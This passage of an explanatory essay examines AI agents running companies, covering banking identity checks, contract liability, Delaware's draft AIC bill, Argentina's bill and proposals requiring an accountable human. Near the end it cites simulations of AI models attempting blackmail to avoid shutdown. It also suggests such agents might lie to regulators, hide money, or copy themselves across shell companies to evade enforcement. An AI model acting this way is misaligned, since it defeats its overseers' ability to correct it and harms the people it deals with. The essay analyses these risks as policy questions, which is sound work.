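BlockEden.xyz points out a similar difficulty with the tax number. If ClawBank named Conder or another human as the responsible party, Manfred was not the official controller. If it didn't, the IRS would probably consider the form inaccurate. The bank also needed an individual's name and identity number, and Manfred has no passport or driving licence.

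None of the published accounts gives good evidence of who that individual was, or who owns Aineko LLC. ClawBank said only that the company works within existing US frameworks, with "ownership and tax rules still applying where required". Rentier Digital's blog post *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* reports that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor but doesn't link the claim to a document. If he did, he may have to pay some of its debts, but a guarantor needn't be the owner. Ohio's articles of organization wouldn't settle who owns the LLC, because they don't have to name an owner.

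The order of events is also unclear. JBizNews reported that Manfred claimed to have a bank account before it registered the company. If so, the account must originally have been in someone else's name, because the LLC didn't exist yet.

According to Rentier Digital, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said in March that AI agents can't open bank accounts because they fail identity checks. Manfred's bank account doesn't prove him wrong, because most likely a human passed the check and Manfred did the rest. BlockEden.xyz wrote that Manfred's company might have a problem under the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Treasury's exemption for US companies already covered it.

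### Meow's one human step

Meow, a financial technology company in San Francisco, has published much more about the steps that involve a human. It launched banking for AI agents on 8 April 2026 and added company formation on 28 May. Its chief executive, Arvanaghi (2026), wrote in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that "each agent can run its own LLC."

According to Meow's guide, the agent fills in the application but must then send a link to the human beneficial owner, who enters a social security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. This takes about five minutes. An outside firm, Plaid, does the identity check and keeps the data. Arvanaghi describes this as the one step that needs a human, "by design, not by limitation". Some press coverage made the service sound more independent than it is. Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*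 reported that an agent could complete the identity checks from a single prompt, and The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* said that no human had to initiate any action.

The human who passes this check is also meant to be an owner or controller of the company. According to Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, the founder has to answer four questions, including who the beneficial owner will be. In *Founder Identity Verification*, a post on Meow's website, Crawford (2026) describes forming a Delaware LLC through Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The agent asked the four questions before handing Crawford over to Plaid. Crawford was the owner, whatever work the agent did afterwards. If another company owns the LLC, the customer has to trace the ownership back to human beings.

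Meow also requires an operating agreement, because it shows who has authority to open accounts for the company. For an LLC like Carl's, the agreement would have to name a human or another legal person, since the agent can't be a member.

By default, Meow's agents can see the balance and prepare payments, but a human has to approve each one. The owner can remove the approval step, so an agent could run an account for months after its owner completed a five-minute identity check. The owner would still be the person the bank had on file and could withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

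### Payment services

Carl's LLC will probably want cards and online payments as well as a bank account. Meow provides banking services through two partner banks, Cross River and Grasshopper, and is not a bank itself. A customer who signs up through an app still has to pass the checks that the bank behind it must carry out. If the company moves to a service with a different bank, it will normally have to answer questions about its owners again.

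Crypto wallets work differently, because whoever holds the cryptographic key can move the money. x402, a payment system for AI agents, had handled more than $600 million and had nearly 500,000 active AI wallets by early 2026, according to figures quoted by the Miami Herald. Most of those agents probably have an owner, though the figures don't show how many lack one.

Hoppe (2026) explains in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that a wallet doesn't make an agent the legal owner of what is in it. If somebody stole the shoe money from the agent's wallet, the LLC could sue, provided the money belonged to the LLC. In July 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators proposed extending identity checks with a customer identification rule for issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar.

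### When does software bind a company?

A tannery that sells leather to Carl's LLC wants to know whether the LLC will pay, but it doesn't normally have to find out who owns the company. This makes contracts much easier for an AI agent than banking, because the law doesn't normally require a human's name for each new deal.

Hoppe explains that US law attributes an AI agent's actions to a human or a company. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because software formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. Nobody has to have read the terms. Whether Carl's LLC is bound therefore depends mainly on whether somebody with authority let the agent act for the company. If Carl gives the agent the company's email account and tells it to buy leather, the LLC will generally have to pay for what the agent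 orders.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* describes an AI agent called OpenClaw that users can tell to "negotiate this vendor contract". It runs on a timer to check its objectives, often while the user is asleep. A user who has given that instruction will find it hard to argue that they had no part in the resulting contract, and it shouldn't matter that they were asleep when the agent made it.

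A purchase that nobody wanted is a harder case. Analysts quoted by the Miami Herald warned about an AI agent that buys a $900 toaster without anyone's approval. If the shop had no reason to suspect a problem, the company that set the agent to work will probably bear the loss because, unlike the shop, it chose the agent and could have limited its spending. A private instruction from Carl not to spend more than $500 wouldn't necessarily protect the company, because the shop couldn't have known about it. The company would have a better argument if the shop had known the order was a mistake.

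Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a mistake of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software belonging to a company called B2C2 sold coins at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and the court held that the exchange had broken its contract. The judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and expected to decide whether the company had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, and found that he had not set out to exploit one. B2C2 could therefore enforce the trades even though no human at the company had considered them individually.

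That software followed fixed rules, so it made sense to look at the programmer's state of mind. A developer's state of mind would be a poorer guide to an AI agent that can form plans the developer never considered. A court might look instead at what Carl knew, but if he never checks on the agent, he may know nothing. Hoppe expects cases like this to strain the existing law, which relies on ideas such as intent and foreseeability.

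Carl's LLC could enforce its contracts too, because the rights under them belong to the company. If a shop takes 200 pairs of shoes and doesn't pay, it owes the LLC the money. But Carl would normally have to hire a lawyer, approve the claim and perhaps give evidence, and he could decide not to bother or accept a low offer. The agent couldn't make him sue, even if it had negotiated every term of the deal.

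The LLC may not be bound by an order if nobody with authority let the agent act for it, for example if the agent orders leather in the company's name before Carl has agreed to anything. The LLC could still be bound if it later accepts the deal or had given the tannery reason to think the order was genuine. Otherwise, the tannery would have to look for another human or company to hold responsible, such as the person who first set the agent to work.

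### An AI manager with humans behind it

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, shows how much of this work an AI agent can already do. It opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the shop's agent, Luna, makes decisions about stock, prices and daily operations. Luna also hires the staff.

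Hiring someone involves a contract, but Luna can't be the employer. The staff work for the human-owned business that runs the shop, and they could sue it if it didn't pay their wages. This arrangement is safer than Carl's because the people behind the experiment presumably watch what Luna does.

Quinn's report shows an AI agent making the kinds of decisions that Carl's agent would have to make. It isn't evidence that the shop makes money, or that Luna could manage without help. A company run like this can trade with the public while humans keep the roles that the law reserves for them.

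### Keeping the company going

The LLC has some routine duties. Many states require every company to file a regular report, and one that stops filing can lose its good standing. That would be a problem if a bank like Chase later asked for a certificate of good standing. Ohio doesn't require an annual report from ordinary LLCs, but Carl still has to report the shoe profits on his own tax return, and the company still needs its statutory agent.

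Software could prepare most of these documents and remind Carl when they are due, but he would still be responsible for what he signed. If he relied on the agent's figures and they were wrong, he would owe any unpaid tax and might owe a penalty.

Suppose a customer falls because a heel breaks, and sues the company. The court papers reach the company through its statutory agent. The LLC has to answer through a lawyer, because American courts generally don't let a company represent itself. The lawyer needs a client who can give instructions, which here means Carl. The AI agent could draft him a summary of the case, but it couldn't appear as a party or settle the claim in its own name.

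Carl wouldn't normally have to pay the damages himself, but the customer's lawyer might argue that he was negligent in letting software sell shoes without anyone checking that they were safe. The Singapore court that jailed Zheng Jia was harsh on him for ignoring his companies, and an Ohio court might also fault a manager who never checked on his company.

Carl may also decide that a monthly fee isn't worth this much trouble and quit as manager. He would still own the LLC until someone else took over his membership. The new owner would have to be a legal person, and the company would need to give the IRS a new responsible party. Once the bank learned of the change, it would have reason to ask who now controlled the company. If nobody came forward to answer the lawsuit, the customer could win by default but could collect only what was left in the LLC.

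## Should the law require a human in every AI-run company?

A legal requirement for a human would do some good only if that human can stop the AI system and stands to lose something when it causes harm. By December 2026, Delaware and Argentina had each drafted a law for AI-managed companies. Both proposals would require some party to answer for the company, but that party could be another company, possibly a shell.

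### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Anyone who looked up Carl's shoe company in Ohio would find no sign that software ran it. Delaware may create a type of company whose name shows this. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, provides for an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Its name must include "AIC" or the full phrase, and its manager must be an AI agent. The manager would work without routine human supervision and would count as the company's agent in law, which a program normally can't be in the United States.

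An AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, who would provide the capital and owe the company duties of loyalty and care. Only the member could sue in the company's name, so the AI agent still couldn't sue a shop that hadn't paid for its shoes. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, and no operating agreement could change that. This would rule out the company without members that Bayern proposed.

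For now, AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which regulators exempt businesses from chosen rules. A committee under the Secretary of State would decide whom to admit. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole law would expire 36 months after enactment. During its test, an AIC could deal only with companies and other organisations, so the agent could sell shoes to a shop but not to individual customers.

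Under the draft, a Delaware court would also presume that the AI agent knew whatever it could derive from its training, and that it intended any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The judges in the Singapore cryptocurrency case looked instead at a programmer's state of mind.

According to Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026), the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee. But Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly, where it would need a three-fifths majority in each house. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents about the draft.

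### Could a shell be the member?

Under the draft's wording, the member can be a human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The sandbox rules are narrower. Only an organisation can apply, and the successful applicant becomes the member, so no AIC in the trial would have a human being as its first member. Carl would have to form or buy a Delaware company before he could apply.

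That company wouldn't need any staff or business of its own, and the draft doesn't require it to reveal its owners. The AIC's public certificate would name the member but could not include extra information about who was behind it. The federal ownership database won't reveal the owners either, now that the Treasury has exempted US companies. One AIC can't be the member of another, but the ban doesn't mention an ordinary LLC that an AIC owns.

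The committee would have some chance to catch a bad applicant. The applicant must prove that it has enough capital, disclose convictions and investigations involving its key personnel, name a human contact and swear that it can shut the AI agent down. The committee can ask for anything else, and a rejected applicant can't appeal. An empty shell company should fail, but one with money might pass, and the committee would learn who owned the company only by asking. The public wouldn't see the answer, because the draft exempts these records from disclosure.

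The member's main duty is to keep enough money in the AIC. The AIC's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has debts of $350,000 and assets of $500,000, including $120,000 in cash. It meets both conditions, because its assets exceed $450,000 and its cash exceeds $100,000. Then a tannery wins a claim for $80,000. The AIC now needs assets of more than $530,000, so the member has to add more than $30,000. If the member doesn't pay, the tannery can enforce the duty itself.

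This could expose the member to far more than ordinary limited liability allows. If the tannery's claim were for $5 million, the same rule would seem to make the member contribute about $4.95 million. But another section protects the member from the AIC's debts, even "by way of contribution". A court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

The duty is worth only as much as the member can pay. The applicant has to prove its own capital when it applies, but the draft sets no minimum after that. The member also loses its protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or knowingly lets it act outside its stated purpose. If the member is a shell with no assets left, the tannery would first have to find out who owns the shell, then persuade a court to hold those owners liable.

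The draft does require one human. The member must give the registered agent the name of an individual representative, who accepts the authority of Delaware's courts. But the representative doesn't become liable for the AIC's debts, and the member could pay somebody to take the job.

Anyone who bought an AIC as a shelf company would face stricter rules than a buyer in Ohio or Australia. The sale has no effect until the public certificate names the new member, who takes on all the old member's obligations. The rule doesn't apply when the member itself changes owners, so a different person could take control while the certificate stayed accurate. The legislature could close most of this gap by requiring the member to name its human owners and report any change.

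### Argentina gives way

Argentina's government initially proposed allowing a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots could run and which would not need human shareholders. The proposal was part of a bill it sent to Congress in May 2026 to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Such a company would have to state in its charter that it was automated, put "Automatizada" in its name, and pay from its own assets for harm its AI agents caused.

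Even so, The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) pointed out that the bill relied on humans at several points. The most autonomous version, modelled on a DAO, needed a human legal representative for any act that required a person's signature and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules applied. It also needed a human promoter, whose unlimited liability covered only the company's obligations at formation, so a customer injured two years later might get nothing from the promoter.

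President Javier Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times* and compared it to the Dutch East India Company. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the company's most consequential act was to burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". But the Dutch East India Company had human directors throughout, so the example shows how much harm a powerful company can do without showing how much worse it would be if no humans ran it.

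Harari's stronger argument was that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named structure to pursue.

On 19 August the government made a concession. Senator Patricia Bullrich announced that the bill would make a "persona física o jurídica" (a natural or legal person) responsible for autonomous organisations, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Cambios en el Senado*. A company is a legal person, so a shell could be the responsible party unless the final text is narrower, although the newspaper's headline presented the change as the end of automated companies without human participation. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill by early December.

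### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but humans would have to own.

The proposal begins with the problem of identifying which AI system did what. One agent can split into seventeen copies, delegate part of the job to cheaper models and shut them down afterwards. If a crime results, investigators may not know which of these systems was responsible or whom it was working for.

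To deal with this, the government would issue each A-corp a secure digital certificate. The AI manager would need the certificate to sign a contract or spend the company's money, and anything it did without the certificate would not legally count as an act of the A-corp. A tannery could check the certificate before shipping leather to an A-corp. The A-corp would have to disclose its beneficial owners when it was formed and publicly record any change. Owners could be responsible for harm that they could reasonably have prevented.

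Arbel and colleagues also expect the certificate to make AI managers careful about sharing control. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave the certificate to an unreliable subagent could lose both resources, so it should share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. This is a prediction about how AI systems would behave under a law that doesn't exist yet, and no legislature appears to have taken up the proposal.

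*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, criticizes Argentina's bill and calls its naming rule "a label, not a leash", because the bill has no registry or digital certificate and doesn't require companies to disclose their beneficial owners. A victim might be entitled to compensation from an automated company but unable to prove which company's agent caused the harm.

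### At least one verified human

Andres Knobel's proposal is simpler and would apply to every company. In ACAMS Today in August 2025, Knobel argued that countries should require at least one human who is liable for the company, and should check at formation and at every change of ownership that this person exists. Without the second check, an AI agent could buy a shelf company that had passed the first.

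Knobel suggests that the human might have to live in the country, and that a licensed professional, who would be risking their licence, might have to confirm the human's presence. Knobel would also stop remote company formation until officials can tell a real applicant from an AI-generated video, and let people prove their identity at a police station or bank instead. Stopping remote formation would be a big change in the European Union, where countries must let people form at least private limited companies online. Britain already requires every company to have a human director and new directors to verify their identities, which is part of what Knobel wants.

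The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre would demand more of the human. Their working paper *The Rights Monster*, published in early December 2026, argues against legal personhood for AI in general, including what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. They want every company that forms or operates in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also propose a national registry linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, much as a number plate links a car to its owner.

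| Proposal | Who owns the company? | Who runs it? | Who pays for harm? | Who can be punished? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC | One human or Delaware entity | An AI agent | The company, and the member if it hasn't provided enough capital | The member, for fraud or wilful violations | Draft, not introduced |
| Argentina's bill | Humans optional | AI agents | The company, and the promoter for obligations at formation | A responsible human or company, after the August concession | Apparently still before Congress |
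| A-corp | Humans, whose names are disclosed | AI systems | The company, and owners who could have prevented the harm | The company and its owners | Academic proposal |
| Knobel's rule | Any owner, with at least one verified human involved | Anyone | The company and the human | The human | Policy proposal |
| Hoel and Aguirre's rule | Any owner | Software may help, but a human has real control | The company and the human | The human | Working paper |

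### What existing laws reach

Markovic counts at least four American states that prohibit AI personhood. These laws stop an AI agent from owning the shoe money or Carl's LLC in its own name, though it probably couldn't have done so without them either. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, a 2025 paper on AI and legal personhood, cites a survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding the kind of personhood that companies have.

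The bans on AI personhood don't apply to a company run by software. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, distinguishes the natural personhood of humans from the juristic personhood of companies. Carl's LLC already has juristic personhood, so the AI agent doesn't need it. A ban would probably not stop a Delaware AIC from trading in the state that passed it either, because the AIC, not its manager, would be a party to the contract.

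California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is more useful to someone an AI system has harmed. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute when it refused to treat the airline's chatbot as separate from the airline. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the case as part of a wider practice of tracing everything an AI system does back to a legal person.

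Suppose one of Carl's customers falls in California when a heel breaks. Under AB 316, the LLC can't escape liability by saying the AI agent chose the glue. But the customer must still prove the rest of the case, and the law doesn't require the LLC to have any money or to reveal who owns it. If an ownerless AI agent had sold the shoes without a company, the customer would have to look for whoever developed, modified or used the agent.

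### Does a named company give regulators a target?

Supporters of AI-run companies argue that autonomous software will do business whether or not the law gives it a legal form. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC would create a "defined target" for responsibility and damages. They expect a ban to push the activity offshore. Both have a stake in the plan. Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the AIC framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the sandbox committee.

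Having a named company to target is certainly better than having no target, because a regulator can sue it, freeze its account and ask a court to dissolve it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the power to dissolve a company is already an off-switch for an AI-run corporation. But dissolving the company doesn't shut down the software. Delaware's draft deals with this by requiring applicants to swear that they can terminate the AI agent itself, which an ordinary LLC doesn't have to do.

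Hoel and Aguirre's main reply is that software can copy itself. They imagine thousands of M-corps that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges and moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and to new ones formed to hold them. The regulators have a company to pursue, but by the time they win, it may have nothing left to take. LoPucki made a similar argument in 2018. Human owners have long done the same thing with shell companies, but software could do it faster and with far more of them.

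Arbel and colleagues recognise the problem and illustrate it with identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are both happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Punishing Anna alone won't deter either of them, and Anna may give her property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law has to treat such twins as one agent and punish both. By the same reasoning, a court would have to treat sister companies that share a goal as one company. A-corps would make this easier because the registry would show whether the companies had the same owner, unless the owners were nominees.

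The argument about offshore companies also counts against the AIC. If Delaware banned AI-run companies, some would form elsewhere, but creating the AIC wouldn't bring them back. The draft doesn't require an AI-run business to become an AIC, so anyone avoiding attention could keep using an ordinary LLC, and most applicants would be businesses willing to be watched. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and want registration to be compulsory in high-stakes areas such as finance and healthcare.

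Hoel and Aguirre don't have a complete answer to offshore companies either. They haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. They suggest that FATF could update its standards so that banks would refuse M-corps as customers. This seems more promising than a ban on forming them, because a company from the Marshall Islands still needs a bank to hold its dollars, and American banks already have to identify a human who controls each company.

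### Do fines deter software?

Suppose a company can make $1 million by breaking a rule, with a 20% chance that regulators will catch it. A $3 million fine has an expected cost of only $600,000, so the company still profits on average. To remove the profit, the fine would have to be at least $5 million. But a limited company can't pay more than it has. If it has moved its profits elsewhere and holds only $500,000, the expected cost of any fine is at most $100,000.

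A human manager faces the same financial calculation but may also go to prison. Few people would accept a 20% chance of prison to make money for somebody else's company. The threat of prison does not deter software, which is why Hoel and Aguirre call M-corps "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". Knobel makes the same point about deterrence and adds that an AI agent could create hundreds of companies that all benefit from limited liability.

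Arbel and colleagues reply that a penalty can change an AI system's behaviour without frightening it, by making its goal harder to reach. An agent whose goal is to sell as many shoes as possible will avoid a lawsuit that would take the money it needs for leather. They note that AI agents already change their plans when a tool is slow or expensive, and they have built a simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to different legal penalties. This is decent evidence that models take account of penalties they have been informed of, but weaker evidence about how a long-running agent with real assets and somewhere to hide them would behave.

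They also compare AI agents with employees. If a Walmart worker goes rogue, the law doesn't necessarily punish the shareholders, because the worker was in the best position to prevent the harm. Similarly, a human who has handed thousands of decisions to an AI agent may not be able to prevent each bad one, so the law should have some way to act on the agent directly.

Harari draws a darker conclusion from the same premise. In a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026), he likens bankruptcy for an AI chief executive to death and suggests that the AI "would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate". Arbel and colleagues themselves cite some experimental support for this, from simulations in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. If an AI system cares enough about its company's survival for fines to deter it,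 it may also have a reason to lie to the regulator or hide the money. Moderate fines that the company can pay, backed by capital it can't withdraw, should be less risky than a threat to close it for every offence.

Prison may deter the people behind shell companies less than this argument assumes. An owner whom investigators can't identify, as in the Nevada case with $81 million in wire transfers, has little reason to fear it. The fair comparison for an M-corp is a company whose human controller the authorities can find, and requiring a human helps only if it leads to more such companies.

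Hoel and Aguirre also worry that evidence of an M-corp's intent might be spread across millions of documents of machine reasoning. Some developers are training models to reason in forms that humans find harder to read. Hoel and Aguirre would ban reasoning that people can't read and make developers of opaque agents carry more of the liability. In cases under the Delaware draft, the presumption about intent would spare courts much of the search through those documents, because a court could start from what the AI agent did.

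### Can someone hire the required human?

Carl would pass Knobel's test, even though an AI agent pays him to follow its instructions. A law that required only a verified human would create more demand for people like him, just as laws requiring a resident director created jobs for nominees in Singapore. Hoel and Aguirre admit they don't yet know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

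Knobel would probably answer that a hired human is still better than nobody, because the police could question them and a court could punish them. This is a fair point, and it is stronger for an AI-run company than for an ordinary shell. Ana's nominee can say that she made the real decisions, but Carl has no human principal to blame and could have stopped the AI agent at any time.

It may also seem unfair to him. If the AI agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, Carl can't review them all, and a court that jailed him for one would be punishing him for something he had no practical chance to notice. Arbel and colleagues' plan to hold owners responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented would protect him. But it might reward him for knowing as little as possible, unless the law required him to pay attention.

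The Singapore court that jailed Zheng Jia held his planned neglect against him, and other courts could treat a manager like Carl the same way. Liability won't remove every stand-in, but New Zealand's experience suggests it can make the job expensive and drive away people who would have signed anything for a small fee.

It works less well on people who own nothing or live beyond the court's reach. Somebody in Lu Zhang's position couldn't have compensated anyone for a serious accident. Delaware's capital rule would help, because the money has to be in the company before anything goes wrong. Neither Delaware's draft nor Knobel's proposal limits how many companies one person may represent, although some nominees in the offshore files had 4,000 each.

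The law could define the human's job by what the person must be able to do. Carl would need access to the AI agent's records, the power to stop it without its cooperation, and a duty to check on it often enough for that power to be useful. Delaware already asks applicants to show that they can shut the agent down. Carl could probably meet these conditions, but he'd have to spend time monitoring the shoe business and could go to prison for neglecting it, so he might decide that the monthly fee was too low.
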